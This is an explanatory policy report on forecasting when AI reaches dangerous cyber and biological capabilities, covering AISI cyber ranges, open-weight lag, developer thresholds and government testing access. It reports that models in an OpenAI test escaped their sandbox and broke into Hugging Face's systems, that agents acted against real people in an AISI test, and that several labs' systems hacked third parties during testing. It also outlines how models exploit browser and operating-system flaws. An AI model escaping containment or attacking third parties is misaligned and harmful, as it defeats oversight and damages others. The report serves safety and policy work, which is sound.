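# Estimating how soon AI will have dangerous cyber and biological capabilities

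## What lead time means and why a government would estimate it

Lead time is the time from now until AI can do a particular thing that could cause serious harm, or until that capability comes within reach of a specified group of people. The main examples are breaking into a defended computer network without human help and guiding a person with no laboratory training through making a pathogen.

Some governments already do this work. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), often before their release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute tracks AI progress in hacking because governments need the information to prepare. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises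 British organisations on security, also makes forecasts, such as *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which projects AI-enabled threats as far as 2028.

### How this differs from forecasting human-level AI

Public debate about the future of AI is mostly about when AI will reach human level, meaning that it matches people at nearly every kind of mental work. A particular dangerous ability could arrive years before or after that. To break into networks, a model has to read code, use a computer terminal and follow a plan for hours, but it doesn't have to be able to run a business or win a lawsuit. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard, so the dates can't all be worked out from a single level of ability.

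*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives two reasons why AI's cyber capabilities have advanced sooner than its biological ones. Whole hacking operations take place online, where a model can act directly. Training also favours skills whose results are easy to check, especially coding, and it is easy to check whether an attack on a piece of software has worked. Both advantages are much weaker in biology. A model can give sophisticated laboratory guidance, but somebody still has to obtain the materials and do the physical work, so a model could match a virology professor's knowledge and still leave a novice some way from producing a live virus. The dangerous capability may therefore come well before human-level AI in cyber, while in biology it could conceivably come after.

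Two people can agree about the lead time for hacking even if one expects human-level AI in five years and the other in fifty. A forecast that human-level AI is decades away is therefore not a reason to think that a particular threat is also far off.

General forecasts also tend to follow the best AI system at any given time, whereas misuse depends on a fixed level of ability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls these "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets". The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once one developer has reached a given level, the cost of reaching it again drops steeply. Toner estimates that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. The date when a fixed capability comes within reach therefore differs for each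 group that might want it.

### The stages of lead time

It helps to separate four stages. The capability first exists inside a laboratory, in a model that only the developer and perhaps a few outside testers can use. Public release may follow quickly. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched the model about a week later. A closed model of this kind normally comes with safeguards that let the developer monitor requests, block some of them and ban users.

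The next stage is the release of an equivalent open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. As AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer cannot undo this. Users can remove the safeguards, run the model on private machines where no one can monitor it, and share copies. The last stage is when an attacker uses the capability to do harm.

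A real case shows how far apart the dates can be. AISI runs cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model attempts a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, was the first to complete it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covered a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot later published the parameters.

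Suppose, then, that an official had asked on 1 January 2026 how far off this level of hacking ability was. With hindsight, and with a forecast for the stage that is still open, the answers are these:

| Stage | Lead time as seen from 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model inside a laboratory can do it | Under four months |
| A model open to the public can do it | Six and a half months at most |
| An open-weight model can do it | About seven months |
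| Attackers use AI-powered malware for ransom against critical infrastructure | Up to nearly three years |

The last row is based on the NCSC's annual report, which called such an attack on Britain "highly likely" by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). This row is a looser match than the others because an attack on a power company differs from finishing an exercise on a simulated network.

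The open-weight row's one success in ten attempts is a first completion, well short of parity. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in six of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. The open-weight lag, the time between a closed model showing a capability and an open-weight model matching it, is the more useful figure. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months for cyber in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, reports a similar figure from a different index.

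The delay between a capability becoming available and attackers using it is much harder to estimate. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) points out that by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. That may be changing. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

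The stages do not always come in order. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS treats the episode as a combination of dangerous capability and loss of control. For forecasting, this means harm can occur while a capability is still at the laboratory stage, without a release or a human attacker.

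### Response time

A date is of little use to a government unless it also knows its response time, which is how long it needs to put a countermeasure in place. In cyber security, many countermeasures are routine. The NCSC's advice, as summarised in ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), includes keeping devices up to date, limiting administrator access and backing up important data. Replacing old software is the slow part, because organisations have put it off for decades. In biology, a typical countermeasure is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which means the manufacturer checks the customer and the requested sequence before shipping. Toner adds stockpiles of protective equipment, broader monitoring for disease, and vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls such measures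 adaptation, because they reduce the harm from a capability that has already spread to a given degree.

The longest a government can safely wait before it starts preparing is the lead time to the stage that matters minus its response time. If the response time is longer than the lead time, the latest safe starting date has already passed. For example, the NCSC expects AI-powered ransomware to hit critical infrastructure by 2028, while GCHQ's planned AI-powered national cyber defence may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. If both estimates hold, the attack will come well before the defence is complete, and the government will need quicker measures in the meantime.

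By the same arithmetic, a government that waits until a laboratory demonstrates the capability will start too late. If a countermeasure takes two years and must be ready when an open-weight model has the capability, an open-weight lag of 4 to 7 months means work has to start 17 to 20 months before any closed model shows it. The government therefore has to act on a forecast. Programmes also run late. The United States was due to update its framework for screening DNA orders in August 2025, and CSIS found the update still unfinished a year later, a delay longer than the lag AISI measured for cyber.

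Toner calls the interval between a frontier model and its widely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer", and sees two ways to lengthen it. Developers can temporarily withhold a dangerous capability from open release, or forecasters can identify the capability earlier so that preparation begins sooner. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute estimates the gap at a few months at most, questions how much delay can achieve, and concludes that resilience is the urgent priority. Toner also prioritises resilience, but concedes that no buffer may be long enough if AI advances fast enough.

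Some argue that lead time matters less than it seems because defenders with the newest models can always protect against attackers with older ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. Dave Chismon of the NCSC is more doubtful because, as Martin reports, he believes defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Better defensive tools would shorten response time, but people would still have to install them.

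### Where things stand in December 2026

In cyber, models have passed several of the levels that forecasters were watching for. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of attempts. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest cyber range. The UK's AI minister said nobody had expected this before 2027. The biological evidence is mixed. Researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful or related task with an AI model than without it. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which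 models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work.

### What makes the estimate difficult

Four difficulties recur: unclear targets, tests that understate or overstate what a model can do, trends that change pace, and hidden information.

"AI that helps someone make a pathogen" could describe a model that corrects a graduate student's protocol or one that guides a complete beginner through making a working virus. These capabilities may arrive years apart. Governments and companies try to specify which capability they mean by setting a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which they judge a model to add serious risk. CSIS argues that any such threshold has to name the harmful outcome, the actor and the actor's existing resources, because the same model creates very different risks when used by a novice, a trained expert or a state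 programme.

Even with a clear target, evaluators cannot run the real event as a test, so they measure a proxy, such as a test score, in place of the capability that concerns them. The score depends on elicitation, the effort they make to get a model's best performance through tools, prompting and computing budget. On its shorter cyber tasks, AISI caps the text a model may read and write in one attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which are fragments of words. It allows up to 100 million on its ranges, which are test networks, and finds that performance would probably still improve with more. So the cap makes models look weaker than they are. The ranges can make them look stronger, since one of them, The Last Ones, has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A test can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Mythos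 Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, even under the cap.

Lead times based on trends can also be wrong. AISI tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It then calculates the doubling time, the number of months in which the best models' time horizon doubles. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for cyber tasks, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. For a capability four doublings away, that revision cuts the lead time from 32 months to about 19. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and in May AISI could not yet tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

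Hidden information affects every stage. Developers know what their unreleased models can do, and outsiders usually do not. The public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face's systems from the companies involved. Capability can also rise without a launch. After reporting on one checkpoint of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, a later state of the same model, which was the first version to complete both of the ranges AISI then had. Attackers also have strong reasons to conceal how they use AI. Where measurements are unavailable, governments can ask for judgements from specialists or from superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, but most of these people also rely on public information.

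## Defining the capability so that a forecast can be checked

A forecasting question is resolvable if people who disagree about the danger would still agree, on the closing date, whether the event had happened. "AI will help someone make a bioweapon by 2028" is not resolvable because readers could disagree about what counts as help. If police in 2028 arrested a man who had asked a chatbot how to grow bacteria but had only bought an incubator, some readers would count that as help and others would not.

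### What a question has to specify

CSIS asks for the outcome, actor and resources. A forecasting question can be scored only if it also specifies how much the AI helps, the success rate, the budget, the safeguards assumed and who decides the answer.

A forecasting question should define the actor, because a word like "novice" can refer to people with very different skills. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's capability thresholds, defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. Other people use the word for someone who has never worked in a laboratory and so needs far more help. The question should also state whether the task is a single stage of creating a biological threat or the whole process. OpenAI tests its models on five stages, from the idea to the release, and a model could be strong on one stage and useless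 on another.

The definition also needs a baseline against which to measure AI's help. For novices, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline is useful because search engines now have AI built in, which makes "the internet" a stronger baseline every year. Measured uplift could therefore shrink even as the danger grew. But no experimenter can give a control group the internet of 2021, so a workable compromise is today's internet with AI tools blocked.

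The answer to a forecast question can depend on the required success rate. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones range in one of ten attempts. That would settle "When will an open-weight model complete this range?", but it would not count if the question required success in half of all attempts. The answer can also depend on the token budget. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so without a stated budget, anyone can dispute a negative result by saying the testers should have used more tokens.

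OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses. This shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed. That is the right measure for an open-weight model, but it overstates what a member of the public can get from a closed one.

Whoever writes the question should also specify how to resolve it if nobody runs the test. Declaring it void is better than answering "no", because the lack of a test result is not evidence that AI lacks the capability.

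### The definitions already in use

Forecasters can borrow definitions that developers and researchers have already written. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models. OpenAI has a High and a Critical level in each of its categories. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Karnofsky (2024) quotes one of these as it stood that year and proposes six thresholds of his own in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. He calls a capability a "tripwire" if reaching it should trigger costly precautions.

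| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Anyone with basic relevant training | Creating a known threat |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a potentially catastrophic weapon, and deploying it |
| Google DeepMind, bio amateur enablement level 1 (2024 wording) | A non-expert | Developing a known biological threat |
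| Karnofsky, novice tripwire | A non-expert | Producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody if the model controls the equipment itself | A highly dangerous new threat, or the complete production of a new or regulated one without human intervention |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Designing and deploying a new weapon without one of the world's few leading specialists |
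| OpenAI High, cyber | No particular actor | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Nobody, or someone who supplies only a goal | Attacks that exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or whole attacks of a new kind |
| Karnofsky, state cyber tripwire | A moderately resourced state programme | Dramatically stronger cyber operations |

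Karnofsky's other tripwires are a state programme with far more damaging chemical or biological weapons, much faster discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws, far cheaper persuasion, and the automation of AI research. He chose capabilities that might emerge fairly soon and could plausibly cause tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In biology, the definitions broadly separate helping a novice with something known from helping skilled people with something new, but they differ in ways that could shift a forecast date by years. OpenAI's High level requires only that a novice can create the threat, while Anthropic and Karnofsky also require that the novice can use it. Anthropic's CB-2 is unusually specific. It describes a team that has millions of dollars but lacks specialists who number in the hundreds worldwide, and a weapon that could do at least as much harm as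 COVID-19. The baseline for comparison is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A model could reach OpenAI's Critical level either by helping an expert with the science or by running a laboratory alone, so a forecaster should split these into two questions.

In cyber, OpenAI's wording mostly covers what a model does by itself, whereas Karnofsky's state tripwire measures how much a human organisation gains from a model. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyber, despite Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

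None of the company definitions includes a success rate, and nearly all depend on words such as "significantly" or "meaningfully". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because their thresholds used terms like "severe" without a measurable condition. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, but a forecaster who uses a company's threshold still has to supply the missing numbers.

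### Meeting a threshold and being unable to rule it out

A developer that announces a model meets a threshold is claiming to have good evidence that the model has the capability. Announcing that it cannot rule the threshold out is a weaker claim, because it means only that the developer lacks good evidence that the capability is absent. The developer may lack that evidence because the model has improved, or because the tests have become too easy to provide it.

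OpenAI made both announcements about the same model within 25 days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, disclosed that after several days of internal tests on Astra, then unreleased, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber. OpenAI paused work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and promised to have government agencies test the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical.

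OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the classification on 1 September and gave the evidence for it. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then directed it at a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that ran commands on the host computer, and in the operating system, it got from an ordinary user account to full control.

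This is strong evidence, and much closer to real harm than a benchmark score. OpenAI still had to judge whether it met the company's own definition, which requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems. The published account describes one browser and one operating system and gives no count of the systems tested, so a strict reader could have waited for more evidence.

In biology the uncertain period has lasted much longer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model gave novices significant help with weapons. By September 2026 Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities. There is now similar uncertainty about the next threshold, CB-2. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, an earlier model, fell short of it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. In February, Anthropic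 (2026) had reported a similar difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research, where ruling out the capability had come to depend on more subjective assessments than the company would like.

A forecaster should therefore write separate questions for "cannot rule out" and "meets", and expect the date for the first to be earlier. The earlier date is often more useful to a government. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Officials who began preparing on 7 August had 27 days before the release, while those who waited for the Critical rating had two days.

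### Why a company's announcement is a different event

Forecasters like questions such as "When will OpenAI rate a model Critical for cyber?" because a dated document can settle them. But the answer depends partly on how the company behaves, and it can announce the rating before a model has the capability, long after, or never.

The rating can come late because the company decides when to test and what to publish, and because the rating has consequences. The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI did rate Astra Critical, it announced in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The evidence and the safeguards may have been ready in the same week by coincidence. An outsider cannot tell, so a forecaster has to allow for the possibility that the timing of a finding depends on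 how ready the company is to act on it.

The final step also depends on people's judgement, so forecasting the announcement partly means predicting how cautious those people will be. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. OpenAI's framework describes the decision as a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the final risk assessment.

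A developer may also never announce that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, so someone who tracked only declared thresholds would have missed Mythos Preview. A developer with no published framework has no thresholds to declare either.

The definitions also change. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and in May it reworded the threshold for novel weapons. The 2025 version set the corresponding threshold at models that could substantially uplift a moderately resourced state programme's weapons development. When Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, it added that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which comes close to meeting the 2025 wording. A forecaster who asked in 2025 when Anthropic would report crossing its upper biological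 threshold could now argue that Mythos 5 crosses it under the old wording but not under the new one.

OpenAI's definitions are also changing. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, and in September it applied the 2025 wording to Astra. Between those dates, OpenAI was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A forecasting question can avoid this problem by quoting the exact wording, with its version number, and stating that later revisions do not count.

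Announcements are still worth forecasting because they are public and dated, and they trigger decisions. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026 and rated one Critical about seven months later. A government can see from this how quickly one company moved between its own levels. But a question about the capability itself needs a judge other than the developer, such as AISI or a panel appointed in advance.

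### Easy tests and dangerous ones

Because evaluators have to rely on proxies, a forecaster must choose between a question that is easy to resolve, such as one about a multiple-choice test, and one about a task that more closely resembles causing harm but is harder to test safely.

The choice is much harder in biology, because no laboratory can ask a model to guide a stranger through making a pandemic virus to see whether it works. In the cyber case, OpenAI could test the real capability without hurting anyone, by letting Astra attack a real browser on OpenAI's own machines and reporting the flaws to the browser's maintainers.

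Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that someone could run in principle. For the novice tripwire, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Easier tests can then measure skills that the hard test requires. A model that lacks one of those skills would probably fail the full test too, so failing an easier test can rule the capability out, while passing one proves much less. Even a model that passes the full test might not cause harm in the real world, but Karnofsky argues that people should then assume the capability may well be there, because they would have no practical way left to check.

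*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay from June 2026, adds that thresholds defined by a finished weapon are biased towards a verdict of "not crossed". A company needs evidence about every step from design to deployment to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but it can conclude the opposite by pointing to a single step where the model is weak. Anthropic's later decision on Mythos 5.1 fits this description. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that most of the case for "not crossed" rested on the model's failure to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice when people probed it for dangerous help.

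The bias affects what companies declare more than what they do. Anthropic introduced protections against novel-weapons misuse for Mythos 5 despite finding that the model fell short of CB-2, and OpenAI restricted Astra before rating it. The essay objects that such decisions are left to the company's discretion. It proposes intermediate warning levels based on measures a laboratory can take, such as how long people need to finish a task with a model's help, or how often a human has to correct the model. Its author concedes that experts would have to choose the levels. Intermediate levels also help with forecasting, because they produce results that people can check within a year or two.

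### A ladder of questions

The best approach is to ask forecasters several questions about the same danger, ranging from easily measured skills to events close to harm. The questions about skills are settled first, so a government learns whether its forecasters tend to predict dates that are too early or too late while it still has time to adjust the later forecasts. Different bodies should judge different questions, so that one company's change of policy cannot distort all the results.

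For "When will AI be able to help make a bioweapon?", a short ladder could look like this:

1. When will a published study first show a model, without human help, outscoring the average virologist on questions about laboratory problems in the virologist's own specialty?
2. When will a randomised trial, registered in advance, first show that people with no laboratory training complete a harmless multi-stage task at least twice as often with a frontier model as with an internet connection that blocks AI? At least one in five of those with the model must succeed. Both groups have eight weeks and the same budget for materials, and the model's refusals are switched off. Before the trial, biosecurity specialists choose a task about as hard as making a known pathogen.
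3. When will most members of a panel of seven specialists first judge that a model, ignoring its safeguards, probably meets the CB-2 threshold as worded in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy? The government appoints the panel in advance, and the developer shows it the unredacted evidence.

Another forecaster might choose different numbers for the novice question, such as one in ten or a threefold difference, but it is important to set them before the results are in.

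The virology question already has an answer, because models passed that level on the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. It was answered first because it requires only a test of written answers, which takes days to run.

The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models left the novice question open. A novice has to handle equipment, notice mistakes and describe them well enough for the model to help. The trial also takes months, and developers have released better models by the time the results appear. The forecaster should record two dates, the publication of the result and the release of the model that achieved it. Lead time ends at the release date, which could easily be a year before publication.

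Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 meets CB-1 does not settle the novice question either. It concerns a newer model and people with some technical background, and it is the company's overall judgement, not a measured success rate. Someone who asks only whether AI can help a novice make a bioweapon can cite Anthropic for "yes" and the trial for "not shown", and both could be right.

The date for CB-2 depends on harder science, but the people involved are far more capable. A funded team with recent PhDs already has the practical skills that novices lack, so even incomplete advice from a model can be useful to it. The panel could therefore say "yes" to CB-2 before any trial shows a large effect on novices, even though companies rank novel weapons as the higher threshold. The two dates also matter for different countermeasures. A government deciding how soon to tighten screening of DNA orders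 needs the date for novices, who are likely to depend on commercial suppliers and known sequences. The CB-2 date matters more for vaccines and antivirals that work against unfamiliar pathogens.

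## Getting access to models and measuring what they can do

Even a well-written question needs someone to run the test. For the newest models, that depends first on whether the developer or the law gives the tester access.

### What governments can see

Developers give Britain's AISI access to their models voluntarily, and the access can be extensive. OpenAI, for example, let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, so refusals did not lower the score. But testing time is short, and AISI's tests of this model ran for only four days in November. On the institute's hardest cyber range, a typical successful run by the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours. Four days is enough for only two such runs in a row, and a slow model that runs out of time will look less capable than it is.

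AISI also has to be able to test safely. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests, after it gave them internet access to match an attacker's tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet controls and introduced live monitoring before resuming most work around 1 October. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause, and AISI published the results of its hardest test of the model three months after the release. While testing is paused, the latest published score becomes outdated, and anyone who relies on it will expect the capability later than it arrives. A long gap between a model's release and the first independent result is the warning sign.

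The American testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) says its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Forecasters outside the government therefore can't count on seeing what it finds.

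Little is public about the rules for American testing either. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Later that month six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety. In December each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. These pledges are also voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline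 for finishing their work.

The European Union goes further in one respect by asking developers for forecasts. Companies can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires a company that signs to define tiers of risk and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and must give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of confirming it.

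A company's estimate of when its models will reach its next capability tier is close to what a government wants to know, and it comes from the people who know most about the next model. However, each company defines its own tiers, so two estimates may refer to different capabilities. OpenAI has already rated models Critical for cyber, its highest tier, so it has no further cyber tier to forecast until it defines one. Companies have to review their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think they are no longer adequate. But models could pass through a whole tier between yearly reviews, since OpenAI's first Critical rating for cyber came about seven months after its first High rating.

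Signing the Code is voluntary, according to its drafters' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, which lets the AI Office request access to a model and evaluate it. The AI Office should keep the companies' estimates and score them for accuracy. If a company's past dates were mostly too late, officials can make its next one earlier.

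California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to publish and submit documents, but it gives officials no right to run tests. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. These summaries are the most useful to forecasters because they can cover models that nobody outside the company has seen. However, they contain the company's own conclusions, and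 the office can't repeat the tests behind them.

Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government more power to check for itself what AI models can do: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could watch a capability emerge without waiting for a company to present it. None of the proposals was law in early December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

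### Models that nobody outside has seen

Forecasters who rely on public evidence date a capability from the day a developer releases or describes the model, though the model had the capability earlier. OpenAI warned about Astra in August, 27 days before releasing it, so anyone judging by released models was at least 27 days behind. The gap was probably longer, because OpenAI had already trained and tested Astra when it gave the warning.

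Outsiders sometimes learn what a system can do because something goes wrong. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) refers to disclosures from the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing. Such an incident proves that a system can do something once, but it doesn't establish a success rate, and officials can't plan around learning of capabilities this way.

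Because the public can't see how capable models are before release, the laboratory stage looks further off than it is. A new model whose first public score is far above its predecessor's suggests that the developer passed through the levels in between out of public view. A forecaster can correct for this by subtracting the usual interval between internal testing and release from the estimated date. The same correction would be a mistake for the open-weight stage if the forecaster measures the open-weight lag from one public release to another, because that lag doesn't include the time a model spends in the laboratory.

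### From short tasks to whole networks

AISI has built harder cyber tests as models have improved. In 2023 it mostly questioned chatbots about hacking. It then moved to capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". These tasks range in difficulty from those for people with no security expertise to those for experts. On the expert tasks, AISI first reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview, but gentic.news reported a later comparison in which it scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. Since Mythos Preview's own score differed by more than four points between the two reports, differences of a few points between models mean little.

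Even an expert-level task tests one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. AISI built its cyber ranges to test whether models can do this.

| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it simulates | A small, weakly defended company network | An industrial control system, with ordinary IT sections | The hardened network of a company doing sensitive research |
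| Did AISI plant a way in? | Yes | Yes | No |
| First model to succeed | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts | A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 |
| Effort | About 20 hours for a human expert; up to 100 million tokens for a model | Up to 100 million tokens in the first tests | Median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra |

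Models were getting closer to finishing The Last Ones before any of them succeeded. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model after Mythos Preview, never finished the range but completed an average of 16 of its 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22. A forecaster who counted only complete attacks would have missed this progress until April 2026.

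The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections and never properly attempted to attack the industrial equipment. Its failure was therefore weak evidence about whether it could do so. A forecaster who concluded from it that AI can't yet attack a power plant would have put that capability too far in the future.

Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separately administered parts, for the main company, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each machine that looks for attacks. The model starts on an attacker's computer that is connected to the network,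 but it has no login details. It has to gain administrative control of the research part by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this goal.

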